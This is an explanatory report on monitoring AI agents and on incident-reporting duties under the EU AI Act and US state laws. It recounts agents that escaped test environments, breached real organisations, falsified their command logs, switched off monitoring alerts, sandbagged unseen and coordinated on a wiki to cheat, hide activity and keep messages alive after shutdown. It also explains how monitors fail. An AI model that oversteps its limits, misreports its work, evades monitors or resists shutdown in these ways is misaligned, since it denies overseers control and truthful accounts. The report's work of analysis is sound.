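Companies that use high-risk systems have separate duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties begin with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at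 the earliest. They would not cover the Polish logistics company's server agent described earlier.

China's Framework 2.0 recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages. Its circuit breakers would halt a system automatically, and its "one-click control" would let an operator halt it by hand. Both depend on monitoring, because someone has to choose the signal that trips the circuit breaker, and an operator will use the control only after noticing that something is wrong. Nobody at OpenAI noticed that during the attack on Hugging Face.

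### Recording and stopping a hosted agent

The basic record of an agent's work is its trajectory, which contains the instructions it received, its written reasoning, each tool it used and what the tool returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors full trajectories when its own staff use models of this class. OpenAI also checks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, which takes significant computing power.

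People cannot read this much text, so another AI model usually reads it first and passes suspicious cases to a person. This monitor can run live or offline, after the session has ended. A live monitor can block an action, but has to judge it without knowing what the agent will do next. An offline monitor can use the record of the whole session, but any harm may already have happened.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live monitor the company built after discovering that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the monitor before using it in training, because a model trained under a monitor could learn to evade it.

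These triggers suit a sealed test, in which any contact with the internet is a fault. They are less useful for a customer's agent, because deleting files may be part of its job on one server but do serious damage on another. The monitor therefore needs the scope of each task. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write down the permitted targets and actions and give them to the monitor. A deployer could do the same. For the logistics company, the scope might let the agent restart services and clear temporary files but require a person's approval before it creates an account or accesses a backup.

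The company should also decide in advance how it will respond to each kind of alert. If OpenAI had required an alert like the one on 27 June to stop a run until a named manager restarted it, someone would have needed a reason to let that run continue.

This monitoring reduces privacy even when it works well. A server agent's trajectory may contain passwords, customer records and employees' messages, and the person reviewing it may work for the provider. Keeping only metadata, such as which tools the agent used and when, exposes less but may not show whether an action was within scope.

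### Why written reasoning has become weaker evidence

Many monitors read the agent's chain of thought because it may reveal a plan before the agent acts. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support the second half of that description. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's finding of a significant drop in monitorability across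 most output lengths, so a change in how much the model writes is unlikely to fully explain the drop.

OpenAI says its worst results come from tests that told Astra to evade monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, notes that OpenAI also tested the model without encouraging evasion, and quotes the card's finding of decreases in its standard monitorability evaluations.

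OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But Astra is also harder to monitor, so the drop could mean that it misbehaved less or that more of its misbehaviour went unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute counted completed attacks in its own simulations and got the opposite result, but it used different tasks and tested without OpenAI's safeguards, so both results may be right. The difference shows why reviewers should check whether a reassuring figure is based on a model's written output or its actions.

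Later designs could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that runs information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning is completely unreadable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard.

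Training mistakes can also make this evidence less reliable. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded or penalised for what it writes there may learn to conceal its actual reasoning.

The EU Code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of a change that a provider should explain in its Model Report. When the reasoning is harder to read, investigators can give more weight to records the agent did not write, such as network traffic, account creation and commands logged on a separate machine. Written reasoning can still provide a lead, and a confession in it is worth taking seriously, but the absence of any mention of misconduct is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

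### Why most alarms are false

Suppose customers run 1,000,000 agent sessions, and the agent goes out of scope in 10 of them. A monitor catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

real alarms = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

The monitor raises about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 are real. It classifies 99.9 per cent of sessions correctly, but more than 99 per cent of its alarms are false because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one.

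If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 252 hours. A company with a million sessions a day would need about 32 people working eight-hour shifts. Each would see a real case about every three and a half working days, and could be right 99 per cent of the time by dismissing every alarm unread. In a related case, Anthropic reports that some of the people who checked its training environments dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

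A company can change the threshold or add a second check. The figures in the second and third rows are also hypothetical:

| Monitor | Real cases found, of 10 | False alarms | Alarms per real case | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 112 | 252 hours |
| Higher threshold: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 7 | 100 | 15 | 27 hours |
| First monitor, then a second check that removes 95% of false alarms and one real one | 8 | 50 | 7 | 15 hours |

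The second check looks like the best choice, but only if it fails in different cases from the first. If both monitors rely on the same misleading chain of thought, both may miss the problem. Checking network traffic would therefore be more useful than checking the chain of thought again.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. For an irreversible action, such as deleting a backup, it makes sense to set a low threshold and pause the agent automatically, since a needless pause does little harm. For an odd but reversible action, a higher threshold and a later review may be enough. Automatic stops are also risky, because an agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The monitor should therefore intervene before such a job begins.

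Comparing monitors requires knowing whether their error rates are per action or per session. The false-alarm rate in the example is per session. A monitor with the same rate per action would wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of actions. If each session has 200 actions and errors are independent, that monitor would raise at least one false alarm in about 18 per cent of harmless sessions, or roughly 181,000 in a million.

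The share of violations that the monitor catches is harder to establish, because nobody knows how many it missed. A company can plant violations and count how many the monitor finds. If it plants only ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of violations would still catch all of them about once in 18 attempts. The planted violations also have to resemble real ones, which is difficult if nobody has seen the real ones yet.

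### What Anthropic found months later

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for the same problem. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three breaches of outside organisations, the earliest from April. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the breach.

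In all three cases, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in each run that the system was real but continued.
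- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get into more of its infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

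These breaches involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but usually ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It did not say how large the sample was. A random 5 per cent sample would have had about a one in four chance of including at least one of the six runs.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August, in a set of overlooked transcripts, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

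The wider search shows how rare such cases can be. The four incidents involved seven runs, fewer than one in a million of the transcripts the first scan selected. The other 9.2 million were not strictly false alarms, because the first scan looked for internet access rather than wrongdoing, but the second stage still had to read them all. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the method works, though both stages might miss a kind of breach that nobody had thought of.

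A retrospective review can also correct the first explanation of an event. In July, Anthropic regarded the breaches as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. Because it had stored the transcripts, it could later rerun parts of them with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and concluded that they had read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly.

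The same case exposed a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new offline monitors missed the PyPI attack because they relied on the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation. Its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after these events, and they may do less well against new types of incident.

Anthropic's review came too late to prevent any harm, and few companies could afford the wider search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that this case shows how expensive it is to find out. A company that looks less carefully may therefore have less to report. Regulators can check this to some extent, and the European Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic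 also cover how they monitor use, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

### What anyone can observe after a download

An open-weight model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot read its trajectories. The developer can still follow some of the Code's suggestions, such as searching public forums and malware collections or inviting reports of misuse, but will learn only what people have made public or chosen to report. Other organisations can observe some of the use that the developer cannot.

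Companies that host models can see uploads and downloads. Hugging Face alone has more than 2 million models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), and uploaders can falsify the description of where a model came from. Cisco's free toolkit compares two models to determine whether they share an origin. It first compares their design and then, if that leaves doubt, patterns in the weights that survive retraining. A match on design alone suggests a shared origin but doesn't prove it, since unrelated developers often use the same components. A host could use the toolkit to find disguised copies of a model it has removed.

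A host cannot tell how people use a model from its resemblance to other models, and cannot track a file once someone has downloaded it. Checking public uploads intrudes little on privacy. Requiring every downloader to prove their identity would intrude much more, because it would create a record of researchers' and hobbyists' interests. Criminals could avoid the identity check by getting a copy from someone else.

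### The survey of exposed servers

Security researchers can look for running copies of open-weight models by scanning the internet. In January 2026, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reported a survey of computers running Ollama, a popular program for using language models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS carried out the survey with Censys, an internet-scanning company. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but the machine's owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting.

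Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries. Of these, 36 per cent appeared only once, while the most persistent 13 per cent accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations. More than 48 per cent advertised the ability to call tools, so they may have been able to run code or use other software as well as produce text. At least 201 hosts had standard instructions that removed the model's guardrails.

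Those 201 hosts are only about one in 870, but the figure is a minimum because the researchers could read the instructions only where the server disclosed them. It also leaves out models whose safeguards someone had removed by changing the weights. However, an "uncensored" instruction does not prove a prohibited use, because the survey recorded what the hosts were set up to do but not what people asked of them.

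The main gap in the survey is servers left on Ollama's default setting, which keeps them closed to the internet. A criminal who keeps this setting does not appear in the survey, so it is better at finding careless owners than malicious ones. Careless exposure still matters, because strangers can use an exposed server for spam or phishing at the owner's expense, or get a model with access to internal documents to reveal them.

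Even when a scan finds a suspicious host, there may be nobody to contact. The researchers could not classify the network for 16 to 19 per cent of hosts, depending on the method. The share of hosts whose owners an outsider cannot identify is probably higher, because knowing that a server is on a home broadband network does not identify its owner. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but often no company can do the same for a home server.

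Surveys like this also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. They collect internet addresses, which can count as personal data in the EU, and sometimes the instructions an owner has written. Researchers can reduce the intrusion by publishing only totals and deleting the addresses, but a regulator that wants to act on the results would need to keep the addresses.

### Deployers' logs and signed files

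The company that runs an open-weight model is in the best position to monitor it. It can record the same trajectories as a closed-model provider, including the full chain of thought. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance that makes deployers responsible for much of this monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance advises deployers to watch for new variants, changes to the repositories they download from, new misuse techniques and newly reported flaws. It also recommends controls they can update faster than the model, such as filters, access limits and human oversight.

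This is sensible advice for a lawful business whose agent might go out of control. For the logistics company, logs of the agent's commands would be the best evidence of what happened on its servers. But logs don't help when the deployer is a criminal, since he can turn them off. Cisco found that businesses rarely record how they alter models after downloading them, so after an incident even an honest company may not know whether the fault came from the original model or from its own changes.

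Privacy is one reason companies choose open models, so it is a particular concern when monitoring their use. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) lists control over data among the motives for running them locally, and Microsoft made the same point in the industry's open letter of July. Keeping logs inside the company preserves most of this advantage, although employers may be able to read everything their employees ask. A law requiring companies to send the logs to the developer would remove the advantage.

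The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance also tells deployers to establish where a model file came from before they test how it behaves. The usual method is a digital signature. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and the deployer checks the signature with a public certificate. If anyone has altered the file since, the check fails. NVIDIA already signs the models it hosts in its catalogue. If a model has no signature, the guidance recommends recording its integrity as an open risk.

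Testing alone may not reveal that a model file has been tampered with. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When triggered, the model leaked a project's credentials. A company that checked for the original publisher's signature would have rejected this file. But a signature confirms only who published the file and that nobody has changed it since. Someone who retrains a model for fraud can sign the result, and a signed original can still have dangerous abilities or flaws.

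Signatures hardly affect users' privacy because checking one reveals nothing about their prompts. They may discourage developers who prefer to remain anonymous. In an investigation, a deployer that kept the signed file can prove which version it installed.

Encrypting a model's weights gives the developer stronger technical control, but it means giving up open release. OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing environments, has proposed a standard under which weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions, and the developer can withdraw access later. However, Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that the system cannot distinguish an authorised key from one that an attacker has extracted from the chip. The standard may suit a developer that wants to place a closed model on a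 customer's servers, but it cannot bring back weights that are already public.

### Police powers

When misuse is deliberate and criminal, the remaining option is usually a police investigation. RUSI wants Britain to prepare for such investigations with guidance, working relationships and skills as well as clearer powers. If the suspect rented computing power from a cloud company, that company may be the best source of evidence, because it may have payment records even if it has never seen a prompt. SentinelLABS found about a third of its exposed hosts on the largest cloud platforms, so police will sometimes be able to use this source.

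If the model ran on the suspect's own computer, police may have to seize the machine or, where the law allows, access it covertly. Either can expose years of unrelated private material belonging to the suspect and their correspondents. The general public loses little privacy as long as a warrant requires specific suspicion. It would lose much more if police treated possession of an altered model as sufficient grounds for a search, because many people download such models for lawful reasons.

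Finding the model on a machine does not prove who used it. If the server was open to the internet, a stranger may have sent the prompts, and the owner may be a victim. Investigators should use connection records to establish whether this happened before they treat the owner as a suspect.

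## Reporting an incident

A company that discovers that an agent has escaped its control, or that someone has misused its model, has to work out whether the law requires a report, and the time limit for reporting may already have started. Most legal triggers for reporting require death, injury or serious damage, but loss of control can be apparent well before any of these occur. Two of the best documented cases of 2026, the breach of Hugging Face and the takeover of a German wiki, caused little measurable harm, and lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report them.

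### The EU procedure

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, it must also inform national authorities. Article 3(49) defines an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

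- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not say how many days "undue delay" allows. The Code of Practice does, for its signatories:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
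|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the outcome is enough to start it, so the provider cannot wait for its investigation to finish. In the first report, the provider gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, its own response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. It notes anything it does not yet know and can submit the root cause analysis later. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident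 is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Since August 2026, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that it can also impose these fines for incomplete information.

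Article 73 contains a separate duty for providers of high-risk systems, triggered by the same four outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) presents this duty as an early warning system for the authorities, but the warning comes after the first harm and can only help prevent later harm. The high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the relevant duty for the events discussed here is the one in Article 55.

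### The three state laws

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, so the American duties come from the states. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It has four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
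- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
- developers lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

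| Law | In force | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | From the beginning of 2027 | 72 hours | Designated state agency |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the beginning of 2027 | 72 hours | Designated state agency |

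In California, the developer reports only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A regulator would have to ask how the agents escaped or how long the company took to notice.

Only the deception item can apply before anyone has been hurt, and a developer has to report under it only after concluding that every part of it is met. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition.

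### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach of Hugging Face

European Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* confirmed that OpenAI had briefed them before it went public on 21 July, the day after its staff found the link to Hugging Face. If that briefing counts as a first report, it was well within the Code's five-day limit. There is a dispute over whether OpenAI was required to report the incident at all.

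The breach arguably met the state definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the legal research institute LawAI. Three of the definition's four items require harm that the breach did not cause. The fourth covers deception, and Arnold and Llerena found each part of it uncertain. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The test was probably not "designed to elicit" the behaviour, since its purpose was to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. Materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest part to meet, because the harm was limited and far from mass casualties.

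They wrote in July, before the detailed investigations. METR has since found that agents falsified records of their own commands, which strengthens the argument about deception. A defence lawyer could still say that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not OpenAI's monitoring.

The case for mandatory reporting is still weakest on catastrophic risk. The statute requires the manner of the deception to demonstrate the increased risk, and small tests of falsified logs hardly do that, even if the same behaviour could have done far more damage elsewhere. California's officials also said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

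Arnold and Llerena also object to the statutes' conditions for reporting. A developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it, yet a report is meant to start that investigation. The developer that would have to report also decides, at least initially, whether the event meets the conditions.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, though future breaches may not be. Fischer and Presta cite them for the opposite view, that the definition arguably would not cover the breach. The disagreement is understandable because the breach does not clearly fit any of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). The theft of private code might be serious harm to property. A leak of personal data might infringe fundamental rights, but neither OpenAI nor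 METR established that personal data had leaked on any scale.

The better argument for a duty to report rests on the Code, which sets a deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches, and on Commission guidance that counts such breaches as serious incidents. Neither is binding in the way the Act is. OpenAI could have argued that the Code's five-day deadline applies only to events that already meet the Act's definition, but that reading would make the deadline nearly pointless, and a signatory that relied on it would put its presumption of conformity at risk. OpenAI therefore seems to have had a duty to report, but it is much less clear whether a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, would have one.

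### Models that are still in testing

The Act's exemption for research and testing before release is another obstacle to a duty to report in the EU. OpenAI never released the research model that was mostly responsible for the breach, so it could argue that it was not yet a provider with duties under Article 55. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have complained that the rules leave Europeans "unprotected" during this phase, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

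The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" against any provider whose loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

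This reading fits the purpose of the exemption, which was to let developers experiment without regulatory paperwork. That makes sense only while the experiment stays in the laboratory. Legislators also denied the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and an escape is unplanned.

The text supports the Commission's reading less than the purpose does. Effects on the EU market appear in the definition of systemic risk, which describes the kind of risk a provider should look for but does not make a developer a provider. The Commission's reading would also make most of the duties apply too late, because a developer cannot assess a risk in advance once the escape has happened. Reporting is the one duty that works well with this kind of trigger, since it always comes after the event.

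The Commission may not need to win this argument for the Hugging Face breach. Some of the agents ran on a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the research model would fall under the same duties if it shared a pre-training run with a product on the EU market. The argument would matter if the escaped model shared no pre-training run with a commercial product, and a court would probably have to settle it.

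### The German wiki

In late August 2026, two outside researchers searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers. The researchers were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The Next Web later put the total at roughly 18,000 posts.

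According to Willison's timeline, agents posted test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and moved to DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed the spam and removed it on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. As the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents responded by making backup copies whose names began with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. The episode lasted 52 days, which press accounts round up to two months.

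The agents used the pages to exchange ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. They also discussed how to preserve their messages after someone had shut them down. This behaviour is directly relevant to loss of control, although it injured no one.

The researchers had good but circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half the agents had given themselves names suggesting a link to the company, much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September.

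It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Two people told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and had kept the matter quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, which would mean somebody there knew by then. But a training or test run can end by itself, and the edits in July are weak evidence against a deliberate shutdown.

The Code's deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. If OpenAI's officials had known about the incident for more than 15 days before it filed, the company would have missed whichever of the Code's deadlines applied, if any did.

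It is doubtful whether any of the Code's deadlines applied to the wiki incident. OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face incident as a security incident and the wiki more like a research finding, and it said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* replied that OpenAI had signed one, the Code. This only partly answers OpenAI, because the Code's deadlines depend on an incident's outcome, and the wiki incident had no obvious outcome that would trigger one. The closest is a cybersecurity breach. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, regarded the agents' efforts to tamper with the site itself as attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed that, and ordinary edits to a wiki that anyone may edit are not a breach.

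No automated monitoring caught the activity, according to The Next Web. Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most of these finds are small and that much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation. It adds that nobody has linked most of the new sites to a company. Regulators cannot demand a report on those sites until they know which company is responsible.

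The moderator who cleaned up the wiki had noticed the agents three months before the public did. The channels the AI Office opened in August would have helped him little. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the public complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties, including the duty to report incidents. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and employees and contractors can use an anonymous whistleblower channel. The whistleblower channel is probably the most useful of the three for incidents like this one, because insiders may know of an event weeks before anyone else.

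### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In late August 2026 the AI Office used its investigatory powers for the first time. Along with the requests about training data, it sent developers of some of the most advanced models questions about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains the Article 91 procedure. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information it wants and set a deadline. It can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and if the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself.

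These questions concerned general practice, but on 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents: how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed this in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

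Punto Informatico calls the Commission's inquiries an investigation, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office opened one after judging OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. However, Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible, which suggests that no formal investigation had begun. No fine or finding against either company appears to have followed by the end of that month.

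The AI Office has around 125 staff for all its work. Benifei thinks this is far too few. The November questions give his view some support, because they were requests for facts that a working reporting system should already have supplied.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

After the wiki became public, OpenAI promised its own rules, which it published on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. They go further than any of the statutes by covering misalignment that causes no harm. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish it.

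According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. It has set no fixed deadline for complex cases, including those that may require it to notify outsiders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have counted as a complex case.

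OpenAI released six reports with the framework. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (The Indian Express) describes a case from April 2026 in which agents that were supposed to work only with local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. OpenAI warned that the reports describe single cases and are not evidence of how common such behaviour is. In October, it disclosed that agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). This case is closer to the deception item in the state laws than anything that happened at Hugging Face.

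A breach in Australia shows how slow voluntary notification can be. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review of past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September by e-mailing a public mailbox. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, conceded in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that the company should have been much faster. He promised that OpenAI would contact affected organisations as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred. He gave no deadline and said governments should set their own.

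Waiting for confidence delays reports more than the Code's standard, which requires only reasonable suspicion. But the Code would not have helped Australia, because its deadlines, like those in the state laws, are for reports to the authorities. None of these duties requires the developer to tell the organisation that the developer's agent broke into.

### When an altered open-weight model causes harm

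Everything so far assumes that the developer runs its own agents. The Dutch firm in the earlier example built its server agent on a hobbyist's altered copy of a US company's open-weight model. Suppose that agent wipes the Polish logistics company's systems and destroys property worth millions. This would plausibly be a serious incident, but it is much harder to say who must report it.

The US company is the only party likely to have a duty to report under Article 55. The duty covers open models only if they carry systemic risk (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*), and this one is presumed to. The hobbyist's change was far too small to make him a provider. The altered model is better seen as still the US company's own, since the Code covers indirect involvement and nobody else has taken over as provider. The company could argue otherwise,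 and no ruling or guidance appears to settle the point.

Even on that view, the company's deadline starts only when it learns that its model was involved, and the AI Act does not oblige the hobbyist, the Dutch firm or the Polish company to tell it. The Dutch firm's agent is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply even after 2027. The Code suggests that signatories watch press and police reports and give companies further down the chain a way to report incidents. If the Dutch firm does not know whose model the hobbyist altered, it will not know which company to report to.

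If the modifier had used more than a third of the original training computation, it would probably be the provider of a systemic-risk model and would itself have to report the incident. If the original model had carried no systemic risk, nobody would have to report under Article 55.

The Polish company may have to report the incident under other laws. EU data protection law generally gives it 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authority, and companies in some essential sectors must report serious cyber incidents. Those reports would show that the systems failed, but might not show that an AI agent wiped them or which model the agent ran on.

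California's definition of an incident fits models with published weights badly, even those above its computing threshold. Altering the weights is not "unauthorised" if the licence allows it. The original developer does not monitor copies on other people's servers, so those copies cannot easily deceive its monitoring. The remaining kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and the developer would still have to discover them.

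When the misuse is deliberate, the offender knows the most about it but will not report it. The first reliable account may come from the police or the victim, but these laws do not require either to inform an AI regulator. An honest deployer can at least keep the exact model file and its logs, and send its findings to both its supplier and the original developer, which is good practice but not currently required.

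### Wider triggers and their costs

Arnold and Llerena would replace the harm test with a test of whether an event would change what the government or the public understands about the risk. Unexpected behaviour, advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security would all qualify. Loss of control would be sufficient for a report but not necessary, so nobody would have to settle its definition before reporting. They also want the laws to cover models that companies use only internally, and want agencies to be able to adjust the list as they learn.

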